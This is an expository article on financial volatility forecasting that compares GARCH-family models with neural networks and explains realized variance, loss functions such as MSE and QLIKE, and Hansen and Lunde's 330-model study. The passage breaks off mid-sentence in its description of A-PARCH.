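# Do neural networks beat GARCH(1,1) at forecasting financial volatility? The evidence since 2005

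## Volatility, GARCH(1,1) and neural networks: the basics

Volatility forecasting predicts how much the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, will move over the next day, week or month, regardless of direction. A standard tool since the 1980s is GARCH(1,1), a three-parameter formula that forecasts tomorrow's volatility using only past daily returns. Neural networks are an obvious rival because a large enough network can approximate almost any relation between past and future. But GARCH(1,1) has already outlasted many rivals. *A Comparison of Volatility Models* (Hansen and Lunde, 2001) tested 330 models and found none that reliably beat it on exchange rates.

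### Returns, variance and clustering

The return on day $t$ is the change in the logarithm of the price, multiplied here by 100 to put it in percent:

$$r_t = 100\,(\ln P_t - \ln P_{t-1})$$

For small moves, the log return is almost the same as the ordinary percentage change. Volatility is the standard deviation of the return, and its square is the variance. A daily volatility of 1% corresponds to about 16% a year, because variances add up over the roughly 252 trading days in a year and the square root of 252 is close to 16.

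Engle and Patton (2001), in *What Good Is a Volatility Model?*, distinguish an asset's unconditional variance, a single long-run number, from its conditional variance, $h_t$. The conditional variance is the expected squared deviation of day $t$'s return from its mean, given the information available the day before. Volatility models forecast the conditional variance, and they are useful only if its changes can be predicted from past data.

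*Risk and Volatility* (Engle, 2004), a revised version of Robert Engle's Nobel lecture, examined daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1963 to 2003. The average return was 0.03% a day and the standard deviation was 0.94%, so the average hardly matters for a one-day forecast, and the formulas below treat it as zero. In the data since 1990, returns had almost no correlation with earlier returns. Squared returns, however, were positively correlated with earlier squared returns at every lag in the paper's chart. Today's return therefore gives a decent indication of the size of tomorrow's return but little indication of its direction. Economists call this pattern volatility clustering. *The Story of GARCH* (Bollerslev, 2022) points out that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot described it in 1963, though only in the last section of a paper on another subject.

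Engle and Patton mention several people who need volatility forecasts. A risk manager must know today how likely a large loss is, and an option trader holds a contract whose value depends on volatility over its remaining life. A portfolio manager may want to sell an asset before it becomes too volatile, and a market maker sets a wider gap between buying and selling prices when markets are volatile. Turning a variance forecast into a risk figure also requires an assumption about how returns are distributed. For 24 November 2003, Engle forecast a standard deviation of 0.76% for the S&P 500. If returns followed a normal distribution, there would be a 1% chance of losing more than 1.77%. Allowing for the extreme returns that markets actually produce raised that figure to 2%.

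### The GARCH(1,1) equation

Before the 1980s, analysts usually estimated volatility with a rolling standard deviation. They gave equal weight to each daily return in a recent window, say the last 22 days, and ignored everything older. Engle, in *GARCH 101*, calls both choices unattractive, since recent days should count for more and a day should not drop from full weight to zero from one day to the next. The window length is also arbitrary. Windows of five days and five years give very different volatility estimates for the same index, and nobody can observe the true volatility to check which is right.

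The solution came from work on inflation. Milton Friedman had conjectured that uncertainty about inflation, rather than its level, caused business cycles, and Engle wanted a model in which that uncertainty could change over time. In *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, Engle (1982) made the forecast variance a weighted sum of past squared errors and estimated the weights from the data. The model is called ARCH, and "heteroscedasticity" means changing variance. In practice the model needed many lags, and Engle had to impose linearly declining weights on them.

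Tim Bollerslev, then a doctoral student working for Engle in San Diego, found a neater way in the winter of 1984–85, after a visiting econometrician asked whether the variance equation could take a more general form. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past conditional variances to the equation. With one lag of each kind, which is what the (1,1) stands for, it reads:

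$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta h_t$$

GARCH(1,1) forecasts tomorrow's variance as a constant, plus a multiple of today's squared return, plus $\beta$ times the variance forecast for today. Today's forecast already contains yesterday's squared return, and so on backwards, so the formula amounts to a constant plus a weighted sum of all past squared returns, with weights that shrink by the factor $\beta$ for each day further back. The model therefore needs only three parameters to use the whole history of returns.

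Take $\omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.93$, with returns in percent and variances therefore in squared percent. The long-run variance is $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta) = 0.02/0.02 = 1$, a daily volatility of 1%. Suppose the forecast stands at that level and the price then moves by 3%. The squared return is 9, and the next forecast is

$$0.02 + 0.05 \times 9 + 0.93 \times 1 = 1.40$$

which is a volatility of about 1.18%. Had the price not moved at all, the forecast would have slipped to 0.95. So a single violent day raises the forecast much more than a single calm day lowers it.

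The excess of 0.40 then fades, as the expected gap from the long-run level is multiplied by $\alpha + \beta = 0.98$ with each further day ahead. The gap therefore halves in $\ln(0.5)/\ln(0.98)$, or about 34 days. Baum and Hurn (2021), in *What good is a volatility model?*, derive this half-life formula and apply it to the Dow Jones index, repeating and extending Engle and Patton's work. Engle and Patton had estimated $\alpha$ at 0.040 and $\beta$ at 0.951 on data from 1988 to 2000, with a half-life of 73 days. On data running to 2017, which include the financial crisis, Baum and Hurn estimated $\alpha$, the weight on the latest squared return, at 0.078, roughly double the earlier figure, and $\beta$ at 0.908, with a half-life of 47 days.

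Estimating the parameters is less simple than fitting an ordinary regression, because the variance on the left-hand side is unobserved. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters under which the observed returns would have been most probable. The procedure begins with trial values of $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a starting variance, often the average squared return in the sample. The equation then produces a forecast for every day in turn. If returns are normal given the forecast, day $t$ contributes

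$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 2\pi + \ln h_t + \frac{r_t^2}{h_t}\right)$$

to the log-likelihood. A computer adjusts the parameters until the sum over all days is as large as possible.

Leaving out the constants, this means making $\ln h_t + r_t^2/h_t$ small on average. On a day with a 3% move, a variance forecast of 1 gives 9 and a forecast of 4 gives about 3.6, so the higher forecast fits better. On a day with a 0.5% move, the same forecasts give 0.25 and about 1.4, so the lower one fits better. Forecasts that are always high or always low fit badly, and the best parameters raise the forecast before large moves and lower it before small ones. Real returns have more extremes than a normal distribution predicts, but the parameter estimates still converge on the right values in large samples, as Baum and Hurn explain, though the standard errors need correcting.

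### Rises, falls and the leverage effect

The squared return is 9 whether the price rose or fell by 3%, so GARCH(1,1) gives a forecast of 1.40 in both cases. This is a known flaw for shares, because their volatility tends to rise more after a fall than after an equal rise. The economist Fischer Black documented this pattern, now called the leverage effect, in 1976.

The leverage effect is named after one explanation of it. When a company's share price falls, its debt becomes larger relative to its equity, which makes the equity riskier. Engle and Patton also give a second explanation, in which the causation runs the other way: news that volatility will be higher makes investors less willing to hold the share, so the price falls before volatility rises. Forecasters don't need to choose between the two explanations. But studies have generally not found the effect in exchange rates, so allowing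 for it in a model can improve forecasts more for shares than for currencies.

Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle (1993), in *On the relation between the expected value and the volatility*, let positive and negative surprises have different effects on variance. The daily version of their model, GJR-GARCH (some authors call it threshold GARCH), adds one term:

$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \gamma I_t r_t^2 + \beta h_t$$

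Here $I_t$ is 1 if the return was negative and 0 otherwise, so a rise has weight $\alpha$ and a fall has weight $\alpha + \gamma$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.06$, with everything else as in the earlier example. If rises and falls are equally likely, the average weight is still 0.05 and the long-run variance is still 1. The forecast is now 1.13 after a 3% rise and 1.67 after a 3% fall.

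A four-to-one ratio between the effects of falls and rises is realistic. In Engle's estimates for the S&P 500, falls have more than three times the effect of rises. In Baum and Hurn's longer Dow Jones sample, the weight is 0.130 after a fall and only 0.006 after a rise, so a jump upwards hardly raises the forecast.

Exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, which Daniel Nelson published in 1991, builds in the asymmetry differently. It models the logarithm of the variance and uses the standardized return $z_t = r_t/\sqrt{h_t}$, the return measured in units of its own forecast volatility:

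$$\ln h_{t+1} = \omega + \beta \ln h_t + \alpha\,(|z_t| - E|z_t|) + \theta z_t$$

The $\alpha$ term depends on the size of the move and the $\theta$ term on its sign. When $\theta$ is negative, the $\theta$ term raises the next variance after a fall and lowers it after a rise. Starting from a variance of 1, with $\omega = 0$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\theta = -0.05$, a 3% rise leads to a forecast of about 1.07 and a 3% fall to about 1.45. Working in logarithms also keeps the variance positive for any parameter values, whereas GARCH and GJR guarantee this only if their parameters are restricted.

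### Intraday data and neural networks

All these models take one return per day, and one return is a thin record of a day's trading. A share that climbs 2% by noon and gives it all back by the close has a daily return of zero. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, use a fuller measure called realized variance. It is the sum of the squared returns over many short intervals within the day:

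$$RV_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{t,j}^2$$

Realized variance is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day. A New York trading day lasts six and a half hours, so five-minute intervals give 78 returns instead of one. Under ideal conditions, the sum approaches the day's actual variance as the intervals get shorter. Researchers can use realized variance as an input to a forecast and also to judge the forecast's accuracy, for which it is less noisy than the squared daily return.

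A feedforward network takes a list of numbers, such as the last 20 daily returns, and passes them through one or more layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A final unit combines the last layer's outputs into the forecast. The nonlinear functions let the network represent bends and thresholds that nobody specified in advance; without them, it would be equivalent to a linear regression. For instance, a unit that computes $\max(0, -r_t)$ is positive only after a fall, so a network can reproduce a leverage effect without an explicit GJR term.

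Training broadly resembles maximum likelihood. The weights start at random values, the network forecasts volatility for past days, and a loss function measures how far the forecasts were from the outcomes. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times.

A feedforward network has a fixed window of inputs. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one day at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step it updates the memory $c_t$ as follows:

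$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

The new candidate content $g_t$ and the "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ all depend on the latest input and the network's previous output. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1. $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new content to add. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output. GARCH(1,1) has a similar memory, $h_t$, but always keeps the same fraction of it, 0.93 in the example. An LSTM can vary the fraction, so it might drop a one-day shock quickly but retain the effect of a crisis for longer.

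There may not be enough data for it to learn when to do so. GARCH(1,1) has three parameters. A feedforward network with 20 inputs and a single hidden layer of 10 units has 221, and a small LSTM with one input and 10 memory cells has 491. Twelve years of trading supply only about 3,000 daily returns, and the square of each is a noisy estimate of that day's variance. If the true variance is 1 and returns are normal, about one squared return in ten will be above 2.7 and another one in ten below 0.02. A flexible model can overfit such data, lowering its loss by fitting noise that will not recur. Christensen and colleagues note that even linear regressions overfit when they have many predictors and the signal is weak. Volatility clustering makes the problem worse, because 3,000 days may contain only two or three real crises to learn from.

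Even the three parameters of GARCH(1,1) are hard to estimate precisely. Baum and Hurn refitted Engle and Patton's model to the same 12 years of Dow Jones data in different software and got a half-life of 84 days instead of 73. Their 95% confidence interval for $\alpha + \beta$ ran from 0.980 to 1.004, a range that includes shocks that halve in about 34 days and shocks that never fade. The comparison is a little unfair to networks, which need good forecasts and not precise individual weights. Researchers can also limit overfitting by penalizing large weights, stopping training when the loss on a separate stretch of data stops improving, averaging several networks, or training one network on many assets at once. Only out-of-sample tests, on days that played no part in fitting or choosing the model, can show how well these methods work.

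What such a test reveals about neural networks depends on what the network is up against and on who has which data, so the title question is best split into three:

1. Does a network beat GARCH(1,1) when both use the same daily returns? Any gain must then come from the network and not from better data, though on shares it may be nothing more than the leverage effect, which GJR captures with one extra parameter.
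2. Does a network with intraday data beat GARCH(1,1) without them? It would be surprising if it did not, and the credit might belong entirely to the data.
3. Does a network beat the best simple model that uses the same intraday data? That model is usually some version of HAR, a linear regression on past realized variance, and a win over it is much harder to put down to the data or to a weak opponent.

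## How a forecast is scored when true volatility cannot be observed

In the 1990s, GARCH models seemed to fit the past well and forecast the future badly. Estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were highly significant for almost every asset, so volatility ought to have been predictable. But when researchers compared the forecasts with later returns, they found hardly any relation. The usual check was a regression of the squared return on the forecast:

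$$r_t^2 = a + b\,h_t + e_t$$

For a correct forecast, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. The $R^2$ of the regression is the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts explain.

Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, list many of these disappointing results. The $R^2$ was 0.024 for seven years of daily returns on the German mark against the dollar, 0.039 for weekly returns on the S&P 100 share index, and between 0.001 and 0.045 for five dollar exchange rates. They also fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily exchange rates and forecast each of the next 260 weekdays. Measured against squared returns, these forecasts did poorly too, explaining 4.7% of the variation for the mark and 2.5% for the yen. Many people had concluded from such figures that the models were of little practical use.

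Andersen and Bollerslev argued that the forecasts were fine and that the squared return was a very noisy measure of the day's variance. The return is the day's true volatility multiplied by a random shock, $r_t = \sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared return, $\sigma_t^2 z_t^2$, equals the true variance on average because $z_t^2$ averages 1, but on any one day it can be far from it. If the shocks are normal, $z_t^2$ has a variance of 2. On a day when the true variance is 1, the squared return therefore has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is larger than the variance itself.

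### Why even a correct model has a low R²

Suppose that returns really do follow GARCH(1,1) and that the forecaster knows the parameters exactly. Let $v_t = r_t^2 - h_t$ be the part of the squared return that nobody could have forecast, and let $\bar\sigma^2$ be the long-run variance. The GARCH equation then becomes

$$h_{t+1} - \bar\sigma^2 = (\alpha+\beta)(h_t - \bar\sigma^2) + \alpha v_t$$

Since $v_t$ is uncorrelated with $h_t$, the variance of the forecasts satisfies $\mathrm{Var}(h) = (\alpha+\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$. The variance of the squared returns is $\mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(v)$. Solving the first equation for $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ and dividing by the total gives

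$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(v)} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\beta^2-2\alpha\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.93$, the values used earlier, this is 0.0025/0.0421, so even a perfect forecaster would explain only about 6% of the variation in squared returns. For the parameters that Andersen and Bollerslev estimated, the maximum is 6.4% for the mark and 9.6% for the yen, so the actual result of 4.7% for the mark is not far from the best possible. With normal shocks, the $R^2$ cannot exceed one third for any parameters that give squared returns a finite variance. Fatter tails lower this limit.

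### Measuring the day's variance with intraday returns

Realized variance is a much better measure. Split the day into $m$ intervals and suppose that the returns in them are independent and normal, each with variance $\sigma^2/m$. Each squared return then has a variance of $2(\sigma^2/m)^2 = 2\sigma^4/m^2$. Adding up $m$ of them gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(RV) = m \times \frac{2\sigma^4}{m^2} = \frac{2\sigma^4}{m}$$

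For a single daily return ($m=1$), this is the $2\sigma^4$ found above, so the standard deviation of the error is 141% of the true variance. It falls to 39% with 13 half-hourly returns and to 16% with the 78 five-minute returns of a New York trading day.

Real volatility also moves during the day, so Andersen and Bollerslev checked the result in a simulated market with continuously changing volatility. For the mark, the mean squared error of the measure was 1.138 with daily returns, 0.048 with hourly returns and 0.004 with five-minute returns. That is almost exactly the decline in proportion to $1/m$ that the simple formula predicts. They then scored the same real forecasts as before, changing only the measure of what had happened:

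| Returns used to measure variance | R², mark–dollar | R², yen–dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| Eight-hour | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| Five-minute | 0.479 | 0.392 |

A few sharp rises in the yen partly explain its lower score, and dropping the two most volatile days raises its $R^2$ from 0.392 to 0.456. In the simulated market, the $R^2$ would have been 0.495 with perfect measurement, so GARCH(1,1) was doing about as well as could be expected for the mark. Some of the other half of the variation is still predictable, though. Daily returns alone give a forecaster a poor estimate of today's volatility, so better data on the recent past could improve the forecast as well as the scoring.

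Noise in the proxy also makes the differences between models look small. In the simulation, the mean squared error of the GARCH forecasts was 0.084 against the true variance but 1.221 against the squared return, because nearly all of the second figure is noise. If a neural network removed a quarter of GARCH's true error, which would be a large improvement, its loss would be 0.021 lower than GARCH's. Its loss ratio (its average loss divided by GARCH's) would be about 0.98 against squared returns, which most readers would interpret as no real difference, but about 0.76 against five-minute realized variance. Loss ratios from studies with different proxies are therefore not comparable, and a ratio close to one against squared returns is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

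### Some losses favor the wrong forecast

A noisy proxy at least treats all models alike if the loss function is squared error. Let $s$ be the value of the proxy, $\sigma^2$ the true variance and $h$ the forecast. If the proxy is right on average given past information, then

$$E(s-h)^2 = (\sigma^2-h)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

Under squared error, noise in the volatility proxy adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so it doesn't change their expected ranking, but under many other losses it can. Researchers often worried that a few extreme days would dominate the squared error, so they switched to a loss that seemed less sensitive, such as absolute error. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) showed that this switch can make an inferior forecast score better than the true variance.

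His method is to work out which forecast has the lowest expected loss when the true variance is known to be $\sigma^2$. It ought to be $\sigma^2$ itself. Take normal returns, with the squared return as the proxy:

- **Squared error (MSE).** The mean of the proxy minimizes the expected squared error, and that mean is $\sigma^2$.
- **Absolute error.** The median minimizes the expected absolute error. Half of all normal shocks are smaller than 0.6745 in size, so the median squared return is $0.6745^2\sigma^2$, or about $0.45\sigma^2$.
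- **Squared error on standard deviations.** The loss is $(|r|-\sqrt{h})^2$, so the best $\sqrt h$ is the mean absolute return, $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Squaring it gives $2\sigma^2/\pi$, about $0.64\sigma^2$.
- **Squared percentage error.** The loss is $(r^2/h-1)^2$. Since $E(r^4)=3\sigma^4$, its expectation is $3\sigma^4/h^2 - 2\sigma^2/h + 1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $h = 3\sigma^2$.

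The bias is smaller with better proxies and larger when returns have fatter tails. Patton gives these values for the best forecast, as multiples of the true variance. The column for fat-tailed returns uses a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, and the two intraday columns assume normal returns and constant volatility within the day.

| Loss function | Squared return, normal | Squared return, fat tails | Half-hourly realized variance | Five-minute realized variance |
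|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| QLIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared percentage error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

These biases are large enough to determine which model scores better. Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, and one model always forecasts 1 while another always forecasts 0.5. With normal returns and squared returns as the proxy, the expected absolute error is 0.97 for the perfect model and 0.86, or 11% lower, for the bad one. A neural network trained to minimize absolute error will also learn to forecast too low. If a researcher then scores it by absolute error against a GARCH model that forecasts the variance, the network can win even if its forecasts contain no more information about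 volatility.

The choice of loss can matter even with five-minute data, despite the small biases in the last column of the table. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, tested this in three simulated markets. In two of them, the biases were close to those in the table. The third had a volatility process that can produce sudden, jump-like bursts, and there the best forecast under absolute error was only 0.35 times the correct value even with five-minute data. Under squared percentage error it was 6.7 times too high. The main problem in such a market is the day's variance itself, rather than measurement error. The variance is hard to predict and has a very skewed distribution, so its median is far below its mean however well one measures it.

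Absolute error is still a suitable score for a forecaster whose losses are proportional to the absolute gap between the squared return and the forecast. The best forecast is then the median of the squared return, rather than the variance, which GARCH models are built to forecast.

### Which losses are robust

A loss function is robust, in the sense used here, if it ranks any two forecasts in the same order whether the scorer uses the true variance or an unbiased proxy. This has nothing to do with the everyday statistical meaning, which is insensitivity to outliers. Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, found a sufficient condition: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the proxy must not depend on the forecast. Patton then found the exact form that a robust loss must have, given some smoothness conditions:

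$$L(s,h) = \tilde C(h) + B(s) + C(h)(s-h)$$

Here $C$ is any strictly decreasing function and $\tilde C$ is its integral. The term $B(s)$ depends only on the proxy, so it is the same for all models and drops out of any comparison. The other terms are linear in $s$, so averaging over the noise replaces $s$ with $\sigma^2$. Losses that use absolute errors, or the logarithm or square root of the proxy, fail because averaging a nonlinear function of $s$ does not give that function's value at $\sigma^2$.

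An infinite number of losses fit this form. Patton narrows them down by requiring that the ranking stay the same when somebody changes the units, say from decimals to percent. That leaves a family with one parameter, $b$:

$$L_b(s,h) = \frac{s^{b+2}-h^{b+2}}{(b+1)(b+2)} - \frac{h^{b+1}(s-h)}{b+1}$$

with separate formulas for $b=-1$ and $b=-2$, where the denominators would be zero. Setting $b=0$ gives half the squared error. The derivative with respect to the forecast is easier to interpret than the loss itself:

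$$\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial h} = -h^{b}(s-h)$$

Its expected value is zero only when $h=\sigma^2$, whatever $b$ is. The parameter only sets how much weight an error gets when volatility is high compared with when it is low.

The main condition is that the proxy's expected value, given everything known the day before, must equal the true variance. The proxy can be imprecise, and a squared daily return qualifies if the expected return is zero. Being right on average over the whole sample is not enough. If a proxy were too low in calm markets and too high in turbulent ones, even a robust loss could rank forecasts wrongly.

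### QLIKE and MSE compared

Setting $b=-2$ gives QLIKE, the other loss that researchers now commonly use:

$$L(s,h) = \frac{s}{h} - \ln\frac{s}{h} - 1$$

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the proxy to the forecast, and it is zero when the two are equal. If the forecast is half the realized variance, the ratio is 2 and the loss is $2-\ln 2-1=0.307$. If the forecast is double, the ratio is 0.5 and the loss is $0.5+\ln 2-1=0.193$. A forecast that is too low therefore has a larger loss than one that is too high by the same factor, which suits risk managers, for whom underestimating risk is usually the worse mistake. MSE depends on the absolute gap instead, so against a realized variance of 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 and a forecast of 2 has a loss of 1.

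QLIKE against squared returns equals $\ln h_t + r_t^2/h_t$, apart from terms that do not involve the forecast. GARCH's maximum likelihood fit minimizes this same quantity, so GARCH(1,1) is in effect trained on QLIKE. Scoring by QLIKE therefore puts a network trained on squared error at a disadvantage, while scoring by MSE puts GARCH at a disadvantage.

MSE and QLIKE differ most in how they treat crises. If volatility is 0.5% on a calm day and 5% on a crisis day, forecasts of 0.4% and 4% are both a fifth too low, and QLIKE is 0.116 on both days. The squared error of the variance forecast, however, is 0.0081 on the calm day and 81 on the crisis day. MSE therefore gives the crisis day 10,000 times the weight, so a handful of days in 2008 or 2020 can decide a comparison that covers 20 years.

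This also affects how easily a researcher can tell a real difference from luck. The standard tool is the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference between two models' losses each day, averages it, and divides the average by its standard error. If the models are equally accurate, the result behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, so values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. Under MSE the daily difference between forecasts $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

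$$(s-h_1)^2-(s-h_2)^2 = h_1^2-h_2^2-2s(h_1-h_2)$$

Under squared error, the difference in loss between forecasts $h_1$ and $h_2$ has variance $4(h_1-h_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$, given the forecasts, where $s$ is the volatility proxy. If the forecasts differ by a constant percentage, $(h_1-h_2)^2$ and $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ are each proportional to $\sigma^4$, so the variance grows with the eighth power of volatility. A day with triple the usual volatility therefore contributes over 6,000 times the usual variance. Under QLIKE, the powers of volatility cancel, and every day contributes about equally.

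Patton and Sheppard's simulations fit this reasoning. They compared several members of Patton's family of loss functions on artificial GARCH data and found that QLIKE was usually the best at detecting which of two forecasts was better. They expect MSE to perform even worse on real returns, which have fatter tails than the simulated ones. The Diebold–Mariano test with MSE and squared returns is reliable only if returns have a finite moment of order slightly above eight, which is a strong assumption for financial data.

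QLIKE has its own problem with forecasts close to zero. A forecast of one tenth of the realized variance gives a loss of 6.7, against 1.4 for a forecast ten times too high. GARCH forecasts cannot fall below $\omega$, but a linear regression or a network with an unrestricted output can produce a tiny or even negative variance, and one such day may make its average loss very large or undefined. Researchers then have to impose a minimum forecast, and their choice may affect the result. A day with a return of exactly zero also causes a problem, since $\ln 0$ is undefined. Dropping the terms that involve only the proxy solves this and leaves $\ln h + s/h$, which gives the same ranking.

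Better proxies help under either loss. Holzmann and Klar, in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, proved that replacing an unbiased proxy with a less noisy unbiased one leaves the expected loss difference unchanged and reduces its variance, or at least does not increase it. They illustrate the effect with 1,500 days of artificial returns from a GARCH(1,1) process. Four forecasters refit their models on a moving window of 500 days and forecast the other 1,000. One uses GARCH(1,1), which is the correct model, and the other three use ARCH models with one, two and seven lags. The Diebold–Mariano statistics in favor of GARCH were:

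| Loss and proxy | Against ARCH(1) | Against ARCH(2) | Against ARCH(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, squared daily returns | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MSE, realized variance | 3.98 | 3.92 | 3.51 |
| QLIKE, realized variance | 5.59 | 5.52 | 4.39 |

With squared returns and MSE, four years of forecasts were not enough to show that the right model beat even ARCH(1), which uses only the previous day's return. The table comes from one simulated history, but the averages over 500 simulations look similar. So when an older study reports no significant difference between GARCH(1,1) and its rivals, the test may have been too weak to detect one. The result of Hansen and Lunde's large comparison, for example, depends partly on the proxy.

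QLIKE's advantage over MSE is less certain than the advantage of better proxies. Holzmann and Klar know of no theorem that guarantees it. In their cryptocurrency tests with hourly data over 1,261 days, QLIKE separated the models better than MSE for Bitcoin and Ethereum but worse for Ripple.

### When two robust losses disagree

Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to using only robust losses. They show that two such losses can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, and argue that there is little reason to insist on robustness if it does not settle which model is better. They instead propose two likelihood-based losses, one using a t-distribution for daily data and the other an F-distribution for intraday data. These losses are less sensitive to outliers, though not exactly robust to noise in the proxy.

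The disagreement can occur even without a noisy proxy. Suppose the true variance is 1 on half of all days and 9 on the other half, and everyone can observe it. Model A forecasts 0.5 on the calm days and 9 on the turbulent ones, and Model B forecasts 1 and 7.

| | Average MSE | Average QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: wrong on calm days | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| Model B: wrong on turbulent days | 2.000 | 0.017 |

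A wins easily under MSE and B wins easily under QLIKE. Both rankings are correct, because the two losses weight errors differently. If a loss is robust, noise in the proxy will not change the ranking it would produce with perfect data, and the true variance will beat any other forecast. But all real models are imperfect, and two robust losses can rank imperfect models differently.

Patton compared two simple forecasts of the variance of IBM's stock returns over 2,500 days. One was a plain average of the last 60 squared returns. The other was RiskMetrics, a weighted average of past squared returns in which each day's weight is 0.94 times the next day's. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics was significantly better at the 5% level with all three realized-variance proxies. Under MSE, the plain average did better, but not significantly.

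So the objection of Reschenhofer and colleagues is a good argument against relying on a single robust loss, but I don't think it justifies dropping robustness.

Under a non-robust loss, the ranking can also change with the amount of noise in the proxy, which is another source of disagreement. This effect is severe with squared returns but may be mild with five-minute data. Under squared error on logarithms, which some researchers allow for intraday data, the best forecast is 0.98 times the true variance in Patton's simple case, but only 0.41 times in Patton and Sheppard's market with sudden bursts. The evidence for a network is much stronger if it beats its benchmark under both MSE and QLIKE than if it wins under only one, as happens in some tests of pretrained models. A researcher who tries several losses and reports only the most favorable one can make either the network or its benchmark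 look better.

### What realized variance gets wrong

Intervals as short as one second would make the error variance $2\sigma^4/m$ very small, but they would also bias realized variance upward because recorded prices are not quite the true ones. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so the recorded price jumps between the two even when the value of the share is constant. If each recorded log price contains an independent error with variance $\eta^2$, every return picks up an extra variance of $2\eta^2$, and realized variance is too high by $2m\eta^2$ on average, a bias that grows with $m$.

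If a share has a daily variance of 1, in squared percent, and a gap of 0.04% between its buying and selling price, each recorded price is 0.02% too high or too low, and $\eta^2 = 0.0004$. Realized variance is then about 6% too high with 78 five-minute returns and 31% too high with one-minute returns. With one-second returns, the bias is nearly 19 times the true variance. This bias violates the condition on which the robustness results depend.

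Sampling prices every five minutes is a common compromise, and for heavily traded assets the remaining bias is usually small. Patton and Sheppard note that researchers generally consider half-hourly prices, but not five-minute prices, free of this noise. They also found that half-hourly data provide most of the benefit of intraday data. In a test of whether a single forecast is optimal, 100 days of half-hourly data were about as informative as 1,000 days of squared daily returns. Where there are no reliable intraday prices, the day's highest and lowest prices are a useful substitute. Under ideal conditions, the squared difference between their logarithms, suitably scaled, has about a fifth of the squared return's error variance. But the right scaling depends on how prices move within the day, so this proxy may be biased.

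Realized variance also excludes price moves while the market is closed. GARCH models usually forecast the variance from one close to the next, which includes the night. Suppose a fifth of a share's variance arises overnight. A perfect forecast of the full day's variance would then be 25% higher than the average realized variance. A network trained on realized variance would learn the lower level and beat GARCH for that reason alone.

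Currencies largely avoid this problem because they trade around the clock on weekdays. For shares, there are three common remedies. The first is to add the squared overnight return to realized variance, which makes the proxy unbiased again but brings back a lot of noise. In the example, the overnight return contributes about five times as much error variance as the 78 five-minute returns together. The second is to multiply realized variance by a constant so that it matches the average squared daily return. This avoids the extra noise but assumes that the overnight share of variance is stable. The third is to fit and score every model on the trading day only, which is fair to all of them but leaves out the risk of holding the share overnight.

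## Hansen and Lunde's comparison of 330 models

The popular belief that nothing beats GARCH(1,1) goes back to a working paper of March 2001 by Peter Hansen, then at Brown University, and Asger Lunde of Aalborg University. They fitted 330 models, none of them a neural network, to daily returns on one currency and one share, forecast each day of the following year, and compared the forecasts with realized variance. For the currency, no model was significantly better than GARCH(1,1), and for the share they found only weak evidence that any model was better. When they published the work in a journal four years later, they concluded instead that, for the share, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models with a leverage effect. The popular belief therefore fits the working paper better than the published article.

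### The models and the data

All the models are ARCH-type models, so each forecasts variance with a formula that uses only past daily returns. Hansen and Lunde combined 55 variance equations with three assumptions about the average return and two about the distribution of shocks, which gives 55 × 3 × 2 = 330 models. The variance equations came from 16 families, most of which appeared in four versions, with one or two lags of each kind. The average return could be zero, a constant, or a constant plus a multiple of the variance, and the shocks could follow a normal distribution or a fat-tailed t-distribution.

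GARCH, GJR and EGARCH were all there. Several other families differ from GARCH mainly in how strongly they react to large moves. The Taylor–Schwert model uses the absolute return and the standard deviation in place of the squared return and the variance:

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha |r_t| + \beta \sigma_t$$

In this equation a 10% move counts ten times as much as a 1% move, whereas in GARCH it counts a hundred times as much. A-PARCH estimates the power $\delta$ from the data and adds a leverage effect:

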